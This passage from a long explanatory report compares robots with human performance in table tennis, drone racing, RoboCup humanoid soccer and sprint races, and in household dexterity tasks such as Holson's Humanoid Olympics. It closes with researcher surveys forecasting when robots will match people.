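| Unitree G1 humanoid (2026) | Beat one recreational player | Outside tracking of the ball and the opponent | Spin, in its model of the ball; varied serves |

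Ace's matches followed the official rules with a few exceptions. For safety, the players did not change ends and could not enter the robot's side of the court. Ace served with one hand, under an exception that umpires can grant to players with a disability. These changes are small compared with the physical differences between Ace and a person. Semafor's *Robot beats elite human players at table tennis* notes that Ace has no legs to balance on and can watch the ball with nine cameras instead of two eyes.

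RoboCup's rules would not allow that arrangement, because a soccer robot has to carry its sensors and they have to be roughly like a person's. Most humanoids that play table tennis would also break this rule. Global Times reports that the humanoids in the table tennis competition at the Beijing games had no onboard cameras and relied on ten mounted around the table. Dong and colleagues compared four recent systems, including their own, and credited only one, SMASH, with onboard vision. Moving the cameras onto the robot can make a large difference, as it did for Ren and colleagues' humanoid soccer goalkeeper.

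Drone racing gives the best evidence of champion-level performance with sensors similar to a person's, because each drone carried its own sensors. But the gates stay still, and the program has a map of their positions in advance. A soccer robot has to find a moving ball and 21 moving players, whose positions can't be mapped in advance.

### Reading the opponent

The controllers also differed in how much they accounted for their opponents. Swift ignored its opponent. Four of its ten defeats came from colliding with the human pilot's drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from flying too slowly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift always aimed for the fastest expected time, so it took too much risk when ahead and perhaps too little when behind.

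MonoRace couldn't detect other drones either. This didn't matter against a single human pilot, but in a race among four autonomous drones it flew into one it was trying to lap and finished third. *On Your Own* (2025) lists races that mix several human and robot drones as an unsolved problem. The Delft team won the main multi-drone race in January 2026, so its drones had at least become better at racing alongside others.

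DeepMind's arm adapted to each opponent during the match. Whenever the opponent hit the ball, a higher-level program had 20 milliseconds to choose one of the 17 skills. It used statistics about both players and a score for each skill, which it updated after every shot. If a skill kept failing against a player, its score fell and the program chose it less often. The program could therefore learn which of the robot's shots worked against someone without forecasting what that person would do next.

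Ace's rally controller takes less account of the individual player. It has nine skills, each pairing one of three places to aim with one of three kinds of spin, and Sony samples among them during a match to make the robot less predictable. The serving program similarly picks a little-used serve whose spin is unlike that of the last one. Between tournaments the team also removes serves that tend to lose points. Sony's chief scientist, Peter Stone, said that most of the learning was in hitting the ball and that tactics and strategy could still improve. Peter Dürr, who led the project, said that professionals remain better at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, according to Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong*.

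At each stroke, a small network in Dong and colleagues' humanoid chose which of nine areas of the table to aim at, based on the ball's recent path, both players' positions and its previous target. In simulation, the humanoid won 89% of points against an identical robot that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random and 73% against one that always aimed as far as possible from its opponent. The last result suggests that it had learned more than to aim away from its opponent. It also tended to aim away from its previous target, which would make an opponent keep changing direction.

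The network received the opponent's position but not their posture or racket angle, and it kept no record of their habits. The human player scored 4, 6 and then 9 points in three games. If they played the games in that order, the player may have been learning the robot's habits faster than it could respond, though three games are too few to be sure. Dong and colleagues mention some earlier research that did try to model what a human table tennis player would do and act in advance.

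Ace could beat professionals without doing this partly because it reacts so quickly. A person who needs 0.23 seconds to respond to a ball that arrives in 0.25 has to start moving before seeing where it is going, using the opponent's body movements to predict its path. Ace needs about 0.02 seconds, so it can use most of the ball's flight to move its arm. Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, the robot seemed to be waiting there already.

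Ace was also hard for people to read. Taira told reporters that she could not tell which shots gave it trouble, because it showed no reaction. Hirano normally attacks more when she is ahead, to discourage her opponent further, but saw no point in trying this against a robot. She also noticed that Ace, like strong players, stops before it hits the ball, which hides where the shot will go.

Quick reactions would help a soccer robot less. Even a robot goalkeeper that reacted instantly would have to guess where a hard penalty was going. Defenders face a similar problem because an attacker can feint and then run into the space the defender has just left. A robot that responds quickly to every feint may be easier to fool than one that waits.

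## Robot soccer tournaments and humanoid races

Robots have competed against human champions in scored drone races and table tennis matches, but there is no comparable series of soccer matches between robots and people. A human team beat the champion humanoids at RoboCup 2025, and nearly every other result in robot soccer comes from robots playing one another. Robot soccer tournaments go back to 1997 and form the longest public record of progress in the field, but the organisers keep changing the rules.

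### From wheels to legs

RoboCup started with wheeled robots and simulated players. In the Soccer Simulation 2D League, one of its oldest contests, each team has 11 players and a coach, all of them programs, according to the league's *Call for Participation*. Simulated players could therefore compete in full teams long before real robots could.

Humanoids first competed in 2002, in Fukuoka, Japan. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a penalty in which the striker approached the ball very slowly, then nudged it past a wobbling goalkeeper and barely into the goal. In 2010 humanoids were still only one part of a tournament with five soccer leagues (Scientific American, 2010). By 2019 the humanoid league had 28 teams from 14 countries, with nearly 100 robots between 40 and 180 centimetres tall (Paetzel and Hofer, *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050*, 2019).

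The organisers revise the rules every year to bring them closer to FIFA's. In 2019 they doubled the size of the field for the largest robots, and smaller robots scored goals in natural light for the first time. In 2025 the largest robots began to play three a side instead of two, Rossi told AIhub.

On a field twice the size, a team just as good as the year before would take longer to reach the ball and would probably score less, so goal counts can hide progress. Other changes make the game easier. For 2026, RoboCup left out the "visual referee", a task from one of the older leagues in which robots read the referee's gestures.

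Human help is easier to compare across years. RoboCup's humanoids no longer need the remote controls and tethers they used in 2002, but in 2024 Rossi and colleagues wrote that human-sized robots were still so unstable and fragile that a person had to walk behind each one to catch it. In 2025, RoboCup stopped assigning a handler to every robot. For 2026, the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2* set a penalty for any robot that could not get up by itself during play.

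Robots still need some help to follow the referee. In 2026 they had to hear the whistle themselves at kick-offs, drop balls and penalties, but a robot that missed it received a radio signal ten seconds later. NDTV's *Move Over, Lionel Messi! Robot Footballers Thrill Crowds In South Korea* reports that team members relayed the referee's other commands, such as "stop" and "resume", through software.

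### Buying the body

For years RoboCup had two kinds of humanoid soccer. In the Standard Platform League every team programmed the same robot, most recently the small Nao, so the results depended on their software. In the Humanoid League teams could build their own robots, so the results also depended on motors, joints and batteries.

Rossi told AIhub that RoboCup would merge the Standard Platform League with the class for small humanoids. RoboCup had also agreed to partnerships with three robot makers, Unitree, Fourier and Booster. Rossi wanted the merged league to stay open to several models, including ones teams had built, because the best robot one year may be out of date a year or two later.

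Only five teams used Chinese robots in 2025, according to *Chinesisches Team gewinnt die Robotik-Weltmeisterschaft RoboCup 2026* (2026). In 2026, 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used robots from the Chinese manufacturer Booster, and teams using them won all three divisions, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). The competition for the largest robots grew from four teams to 22 in a year, as Irving (2026) reported in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*.

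Leipzig University of Applied Sciences (HTWK) entered two teams in 2025. The team with new Booster robots won its final 11–0, while the team with the usual Nao robots lost in the quarter-finals of another league, according to HTWK Leipzig (2025). These results give only a rough idea of how much the robot's body matters, because the teams faced different opponents. But Jens Wagner, one of the team's supervisors, says in HTWK Leipzig's *Robot football* (2026) that the progress of recent months equalled several years' work.

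A large part of that jump came from buying a better robot, and a team can't repeat it until somebody sells a much better one. Extending the improvement between 2024 and 2026 in a straight line would therefore be a mistake.

Software still makes a difference between teams that use the same robot. In the 2026 Middle division, all 16 teams used the Booster K1. B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German AI research centre DFKI, won all eight of its games, by an average of 9.2 goals to 0.4. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) attributes this partly to B-Human training its own movements for running, shooting and standing up, while many rivals used the manufacturer's.

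The rules also affect which body sizes win. The Large division admits robots up to 1.90 metres tall and 80 kilograms, but smaller ones can also enter. Its top three teams all used the Booster T1, which is 1.18 metres tall, about the height of a six-year-old, according to Kiến Thức's *Robot Trung Quốc thống trị RoboCup, nhắm World Cup 2050* (2026). The tallest robot at the tournament was 1.60 metres.

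Nakagawa (2026), a roboticist who has followed RoboCup since its first tournament, writes in *［ロボカップ世界大会2026］ヒューマノイドとフィジカルAIが変える競技…現地レポート前編* that small, agile robots have an advantage because the rules set no clear lower limit on size. Teams that make sensible choices under these rules may therefore move away from the 2050 goal. Nakagawa also saw teams that built their own robots spend so much effort on hardware that they had little left for software and tactics. The league plans to raise its size limits and eventually keep two categories, one for robots that could play children up to age ten and another for robots that could play teenagers and adults.

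### Eleven against eleven

On 5 July 2026, after the official competition in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human and the HTWK Robots played an exhibition match that RoboCup called the first between two full teams of real humanoids. B-Human won 4–0, having already beaten the HTWK Robots 6–0 in the Middle division final.

The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the Incheon match a full-sized game, but the robots were about 95 centimetres tall and weighed 19.5 kilograms, according to Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026). The field was scaled down, though DFKI describes it as significantly larger than the usual one. DFKI also describes the K1 as faster than the Nao, but it gives neither the field's dimensions nor the robot's speed. It says the match lasted one half, while Electronics For You puts the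 length at 45 minutes.

Neither team was complete: Nakagawa counted ten robots on B-Human's side and nine on HTWK's. The robots used the official 2026 World Cup ball and handled it clumsily. KIJK's *Filmpje* reports that they fell over regularly, tried to get up, and sometimes needed help.

The match showed that about twenty robots could share a field and play recognisable soccer. According to DFKI, B-Human benefited from its passing, which a crowd of robots all chasing the ball could not have managed. But a single exhibition between the two best teams of one division is weak evidence of how reliably robots can play this way, and neither team had to defend against anything faster than another K1.

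Organisers and news outlets often describe robot soccer matches as firsts, and some of these claims are wrong. In June 2025 Beijing hosted what its promoters called the first fully autonomous three-a-side match between humanoids. People carried some robots off on stretchers, according to The Independent's *Collisions and collapses*.

That August the city hosted a five-a-side match at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, and TRT World repeated a Chinese newspaper's claim that this was another world first. Each team had two forwards, two defenders and a goalkeeper, and the match had two 15-minute halves. Some robots fell in collisions but soon got up. The rules allowed more physical contact than human soccer does. They also made opponents wait ten seconds after a free kick before challenging for the ball, to give the robots time to carry out a plan.

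A year later, *Das weltweit erste 7-gegen-7-Roboter-Fußball-Schaupspiel* (2026), published on a Chinese state news site, described a match at the second Games as the first seven-a-side game between fully autonomous humanoids. But B-Human had played and photographed a seven-a-side game against the Nao Devils, a team from Dortmund, at RoboCup 2022. The claims may be true of larger robots, but they make progress look more sudden than it was.

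B-Human also won both soccer competitions at the second Games. The fields measured 22 by 14 metres, about 4% of the area of a full-size pitch. In the Games' own tournament, B-Human won its first three matches 21–1, 21–1 and 24–0 before beating HTWK 13–3 in the final, according to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026). In the 24–0 match, it scored a goal every 75 seconds on average. These scores show that B-Human was much better than its opponents and that most robot teams defend badly, but they can't show how B-Human would do against ten-year-old children.

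### What went wrong at Incheon

A tournament tests abilities that laboratory experiments usually leave out, because teams have to get everything working together in an unfamiliar place within a couple of days. UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team led by Peter Stone and Joydeep Biswas, finished fourth of 22 in its division. Irving writes that the field at Incheon was larger and more open than the team's practice field, which made it harder for the robots to locate themselves and find the ball. The team also had to borrow a third robot with different cameras and firmware from its own two, and spent much of the first two days adapting its software.

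The robots also made poor decisions. At indirect free kicks, a robot repeatedly tried to pass when it had no teammate on the field. The striker took so long to line itself up with the ball and the goal that defenders often had time to block the shot. Wang and colleagues had already trained their controller to avoid this delay.

The software of the Hamburg Bit-Bots, runners-up in the Small division, kept mistaking the silver feet of the team's own robots for the ball. The team's *World Cup in Incheon* (2026) explains that they covered the feet with black tape, then retrained the network on images of the mistake and switched to a better model. They also had no working kick until the robot's manufacturer supplied one the day before the team left Germany.

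One robot received the tournament's first red card after two yellow cards for unsafe challenges, according to Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026).

Few of these problems had much to do with strength or speed. A ten-year-old can start playing right away on a bigger pitch in different boots, while a robot team may need days of reprogramming. The time a team needs to adapt to a new field might be a useful measure of progress, but nobody at RoboCup seems to record it.

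### Races against the clock

A race, unlike a soccer match, allows robots and people to be timed over the same distance. Beijing held its first half marathon with humanoids in April 2025. Mukherjee (2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*) reports that only six of the 21 robots finished. Operators guided the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), and the winning robot took 2:40:42.

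A year later more than 100 teams entered, and about 40% of the robots navigated on their own. The phone maker Honor's robot Lightning won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds without anyone steering it. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished in 48:19, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). The organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised 48:19 to about 57:59, behind Honor's three autonomous robots. Lightning was only about 4% slower before the adjustment, so navigating on its own slowed it little on a course without traffic. The robots ran on separate tracks from the 12,000 human runners, according to The Nation's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026).

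However, Lightning hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint. According to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026), staff made adjustments before it crossed the line.

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra won the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. The table lists its times, from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), beside the men's world records. It also includes the half marathon results.

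| Race | Best robot time | Human record | Who steered the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 57:20 | Human operators |
| Half marathon, 2026 | 48:19 | 57:20 | Human operators |
| Half marathon, 2026 | 50:26 | 57:20 | The robot |
| 100 metres, 2026 | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | Unclear |
| 400 metres, 2026 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | Unclear |
| 1,500 metres, 2026 | 2:21.6 | 3:26.0 | Unclear |

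Global Times' reports on the 100 metres do not mention whether anyone steered the robots. They also give different best times for 2025. *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives 21.50 seconds, while *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives over 12 seconds. With the 2026 time of 8.64 seconds, robots became about 2.5 times as fast in a year by the first figure, or about 1.4 times as fast if the 2025 best was just over 12 seconds.

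The 1,500 metres may be the most impressive result. Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.6 metres per second, slightly faster than Usain Bolt's average when he set the 100 metres world record. The average speed for the human 1,500 metres record is about 30% lower than for the 100 metres record, but the robot's speed fell by only about 8% between the two distances. This suggests that a soccer robot might still be able to sprint in the last ten minutes, when human players are tired, if its battery and cooling can cope with constant stops and starts.

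Races show much less about other kinds of movement. After running 8.86 seconds in an earlier round, the robot hit the padded barrier beyond the finish and fell, and sparks flew from its waist. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes (ETV Bharat, *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record*, 2026). Scott Walter, a robotics researcher quoted by Live Science, thinks the records came mostly from optimising the machines mechanically for a single task.

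Large entry numbers can also make the field look more varied than it is. The second Games had 666 teams, but three of the four finalists in the 400 metres used the same model, Honor's Lightning, and finished within 0.7 seconds of one another, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The published times are also those of the winners. Reports on the 2025 half marathon are unusual because they include the number of robots that failed, which was most of them.

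### Measuring the gap to human teams

Rossi and colleagues don't think a match against the World Cup winners would be enough to show whether robots can beat people at soccer. They ask whether it would still be soccer if one player ran twice as fast as everyone else, or if robots scored without passing. Peter Stone and Maike Paetzel-Prüsmann led the writing of this passage.

They suggest agreeing beforehand on limits like those Stone and colleagues proposed, so that people would generally accept a robot win as proof that robots are better at soccer. In their 2024 paper, they called these considerations rather futuristic. The fastest running humanoid they knew of was Honda's Asimo, at 9 kilometres per hour, while Usain Bolt had reached almost 45. Tiangong Ultra has since averaged almost 42 kilometres per hour over 100 metres, so a limit on running speed is no longer a distant concern.

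Robot teams already break the proposed limit on communication, which would allow only sounds that people can hear. In the 2026 league, each team could send 12,000 radio messages per game, each up to 512 bytes long. That is about six megabytes, roughly the text of several long novels and more than human players could shout to each other during a game.

These limits would help to judge a match in 2050, but they don't measure how far behind the robots are now. RoboCup promised in its newsletter to track the league's progress with fitness tests and leaderboard challenges, separately from checks on robots' size and weight. If the tests stay the same each year, they could show improvement that match scores hide when the rules change. But they would still test skills one at a time, and the Texas team's failures came from combining skills during a game.

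Chess programs were rated on the same scale as people years before Deep Blue, because they played rated human opponents. Robot soccer teams mostly play one another, so the goals a team such as B-Human scores don't show how it compares with human players.

A yearly series against people would fix this. The organisers could keep the same rules and field each year, choose human opponents of a stated age and standard, and publish the score. Robots would probably lose for years, but changes in the margin would show how quickly they were catching up. The planned category for robots that could play children aged up to ten would be a good place to start, although parents would want firm limits on how hard the robots can kick. The Next Web reports that robots with powerful kicks have already hurt bystanders at other events.

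## Hands and household tasks

Only the goalkeeper may handle the ball in open play, so a robot team could in principle win the World Cup even if its players couldn't button a shirt. Dexterity, or skill at handling objects with the hands, is the largest physical ability that the 2050 goal leaves out.

At the August 2026 games in Beijing, robots had to connect cables, charge electric cars and do restaurant work as well as race, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). Another event was picking up beans with tweezers, which the Australian roboticist Jonathan Roberts thought might be the most exciting of all. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that robot sprinters beat the human record, but robots struggled to hammer nails.

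One reason is that hands need to be more accurate than legs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass.

### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Most recent progress in dexterity has come from learning from demonstration. People use their hands without knowing quite how they do it, so they can't write the skill down as a program, but they can show it to a robot. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at the company Robust.AI, described the usual method in a blog post, which his colleague Rodney Brooks quotes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. It works roughly like this:

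1. A person steers the robot through a task. Many laboratories use two copies of the robot, and one copies whatever the person does with the other. Some use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers instead. The robot records its camera images and its movements. Each recording lasts 10 to 30 seconds, and the person repeats the task hundreds of times.
2. A neural network receives the images from one moment in a recording and predicts the movement that came next. The training algorithm compares this with what the person actually did and adjusts the network to shrink the difference.
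3. The trained network takes control of the robot. It looks at the scene, makes a short movement and looks again, so it keeps responding to where the towel is now.
4. Engineers note where the robot fails, collect more examples of those situations and train it again.

The network is rarely trained from scratch. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that companies now begin with a model already trained on text and images. Such a model can recognise a teapot before anyone shows it how to fill one.

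Earlier methods failed on cloth because it can take so many shapes. A wooden block on a table rests on one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways, and an engineer can't write a rule for each. The humanoid maker Figure says in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that its robot has no explicit model of a towel's shape, because such models are unreliable for soft objects. The network only has to predict what a person would do next with a towel that looks like the one in front of it.

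Towels are also forgiving. If the robot pulls a corner and the towel doesn't lie flat, it can pull again, and nothing has broken.

Holson listed four limits of this method as it stood in September 2025:

- The person steering the robot can't feel the forces at its wrists, so the recordings contain no examples of using force carefully.
- The person can do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing the hand.
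- The robot's hands have almost no sense of touch.
- Movements are accurate to only about 1 to 3 centimetres, judging from the videos that companies had released.

Folding a towel doesn't require any of the abilities robots still lack. A robot can do it with gentle pulls and a simple pinch, it can see whether it is holding the cloth, and an error of 2 centimetres hardly matters.

### Holson's humanoid olympics

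Holson then chose 15 everyday tasks that he thought would force robots past those limits, and filmed himself doing them. He called them the Humanoid Olympic Games and grouped them into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Go through a self-closing door by pushing it | Go through a self-closing door while holding it open |
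| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange |
| Wet hands | Wipe a countertop | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

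Holson expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within two months and the hardest gold ones after a year or more. On 22 December 2025, about three months after he set the challenge, the company Physical Intelligence published its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company shows its robot completing ten within the rules, so the eleventh is probably peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool that the rules did not allow. The robot could not hang up the shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

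Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up the socks. When Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the silver door, the dress shirt and the orange were the only tasks from the first round still unclaimed. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

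A task counted as complete if a robot did it once on an uncut video. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through a task. The company doesn't give the number of attempts, so the precision of these averages is unclear. If a robot had a 52% chance of completing each chore and failures were independent, it would complete five in a row about 4% of the time.

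But the company wasn't trying to maximize its success rate. Most of the work was recording demonstrations, under nine hours of them for most tasks, and the company did not use reinforcement learning to make the results more reliable. It also tried the same training on a model previously trained on text and images but no robot data, and that model completed none of the tasks.

The robots were slow as well. Rivière and Denain estimate that they took 2.5 times as long as a person to make the sandwich, about five times as long to use the key, and about 20 times as long to fold the inside-out T-shirt. Holson's second round allows a robot ten times as long as a person, so the T-shirt attempt would have been too slow.

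### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in the same month as Holson's challenge that today's humanoids would not learn dexterity from video of people using their hands. He thought a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Figure had just announced in *Project Go-Big* that it would train its robots on first-person video, and Tesla was recording workers with helmet cameras as they folded T-shirts.

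The companies hoped to repeat the success of machine learning in recognising speech, labelling images and producing text. Brooks argued that in all three, engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what mattered, although people tend to say that the computer learned everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image networks look for the same pattern in every part of a picture, an idea from studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as words and parts of words.

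People have been able to record and play back sound and pictures for more than a century, but nobody can do the same with what a hand feels. Brooks concluded that companies would be training robots on data that lacked the most important part.

He also had evidence that hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment filmed in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and took about four times as long.

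Today's systems mostly learn to map current sensor readings directly to actions. Brooks also thinks that people often follow a plan and use touch to judge when to adjust it, and that robots would need to learn to do both.

### What the completed tasks did not need

Holson's events test this argument well because Brooks had cited them as tasks any eight-year-old can do, and because Holson had picked some of them to require force or touch. He thought spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, and that keys and socks needed a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did all four with cameras and two-fingered pincers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints remarks in which Holson said he had been wrong on every count.

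The cameras seem to have supplied some of the missing information about force. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence puts a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers. The rubber on the fingers bends when the robot grips something, and the knife bends when it presses on bread, so the network can learn to judge force by sight. This counts against Brooks's view that the data has to come from touch, but it fits his broader point that a robot can't learn a skill from data that leaves out what the skill depends on.

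Johansson's experiment may support a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks drew from it. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though she was slow and clumsy, as were the robots in Holson's events. Touch may affect how quickly and reliably a hand does a task more than whether it can do the task at all. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and the robots could do neither.

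The first set of events also left out several abilities that people use all the time:

- Speed: Holson noted that none of the tasks required fast movement. The second round includes catching an egg thrown from about a metre away, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo.
- Working out of sight: a wrist camera can't help a robot find keys in a pocket, and Holson said that nobody yet knows how robots will do this.
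- Thoroughness: some readers complained that robots could pass the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge about. The second round requires a robot to remove a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue.
- New objects: Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain take this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks.

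Physical Intelligence's results also don't test the plan that Brooks attacked, because its demonstrations came from people steering the robots and not from video of human hands. A later experiment by Figure comes closer to testing it. In September 2026 Figure released Helix 2.5, a model first trained on more than 16 million videos of people, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. Figure trained two copies of the model on the same examples of three chores, but only one had first been trained on the videos. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that in unfamiliar homes the copy trained on the videos completed 56% of trials and the other completed 9%.

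So recordings of people can teach a robot a good deal, but the three chores (making beds, folding towels and picking up toys) are the kind that Holson had already said need little touch. Nobody has shown the same gain on a task like lighting a match.

Companies have started collecting the touch data that Brooks said was missing. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the model before Helix 2.5, which took readings from touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. Sunday pays people to do chores in $400 gloves that record how hard they grip, Jacobs reports in *The age of household robots might finally be here*. Brooks may be right that robots need touch data, but it may be easier to get than he thought.

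### Known tasks and unfamiliar homes

A robot can do a task reliably in one place and fail at it in another. In Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), engineers trained a model to fold clothes using recordings from a few places, then tested it 50 times in those places and 50 times in new ones with new clothes. It succeeded in 96% of tests in the familiar places and 14% in the new ones. When the model had first trained on Sunday's full collection of glove recordings from many homes, it succeeded in all 100 tests.

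Most robots at work in 2026 have the advantage of a familiar place. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes a warehouse where robots from Ultra packed customer orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people had to help for about 17 minutes in every eight hours. The helpers work remotely, so one person can presumably look after several robots, and each intervention becomes a new training example.

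Rivière and Denain found even better results on narrower jobs. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. This is a harder test of hands than folding towels because the connectors are on cables that twist and sag, but a battery factory can present the same connector in the same place every time.

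Two companies have published large tests in homes their robots had never seen. In July 2026, Sunday's robot, Memo, successfully folded 99.1% of 785 garments, with a median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds each. Memo has wheels and two pincers, so it isn't a humanoid in the sense of the 2050 goal. Before the test, Sunday specified which garments it would cover, from baby clothes to size 8XL shirts, and excluded socks, bras and underwear. At the same success rate, about one in four loads of 30 garments would include at least one failure, and a load would take about 70 minutes.

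Figure's test was harder because its humanoid attempted whole chores in 30 homes in the San Francisco area, and any safety intervention counted as a failure.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Put the pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth; one minute per pillow and per side | 67% |
| Fold towels | Bring the four corners of each towel within an inch of one another; three minutes per towel | 62% |
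| Tidy a living room | Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket; one minute per toy | 40% |

Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 trials, an overall rate of 56%. Sunday and Figure counted success differently, so their results don't show that Sunday's robot is nearly twice as good. Sunday counted each garment separately, and it counted a fold as successful even if the edges were more than two inches out of line, though it took a star off the quality score. Figure gave no credit for a room with one toy left on the floor. A robot that deals with each toy correctly 94% of the time would clear all 14 in only about 40% of rooms, so Figure's robot may be better at single movements than its overall rate suggests.

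According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's Helix 2.5 model did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as its predecessor had done in a single place where it had trained, and needed only half as much task data. But it was still slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration.

Neither test covered chores that require a robot to combine many skills. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has shown a humanoid loading a dishwasher only about 40% more slowly than a person, but in one kitchen and without small cutlery. Roberts considers reliably loading and unloading a dishwasher harder than sending people to the Moon. He thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a plate slipping, and working out what to do next. A robot also has to remember where the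 dishwasher is after leaving the room. Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday, said in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that many current models have too little memory for jobs that involve moving between rooms.

For now, companies that sell home robots plan to have people help with tasks the robots can't do. The robotics company 1X takes orders for a $20,000 humanoid called NEO, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through tasks it doesn't know, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This may be a sensible way to sell an unfinished robot, but it also lets the expert see into the house.

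## Surveys, forecasting questions and dated predictions

In 2016 AI researchers expected that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical worker in a clothes shop. Robots can now fold most garments, but they take a couple of minutes on each. The same researchers expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres by about 2028, and robots reached that speed in 2026. Checking these older forecasts helps in judging newer ones about soccer.

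### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known surveys. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each question about a task went to a random group of respondents, so only 30 people answered the one about laundry and 28 the one about the race.

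Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two larger surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The surveys counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to, so the dates are not forecasts of when anyone could buy such a robot.

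The writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He used the median answer to each question, which gives somewhat different dates from the fitted curves.

| Task | 2016 survey, fitted curves | 2016 survey, median answer | 2022 survey, median answer | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | Robots fold most garments, but slowly |
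| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | A robot ran a half marathon at a faster pace in April 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | Not done when Alexander checked in 2023 |

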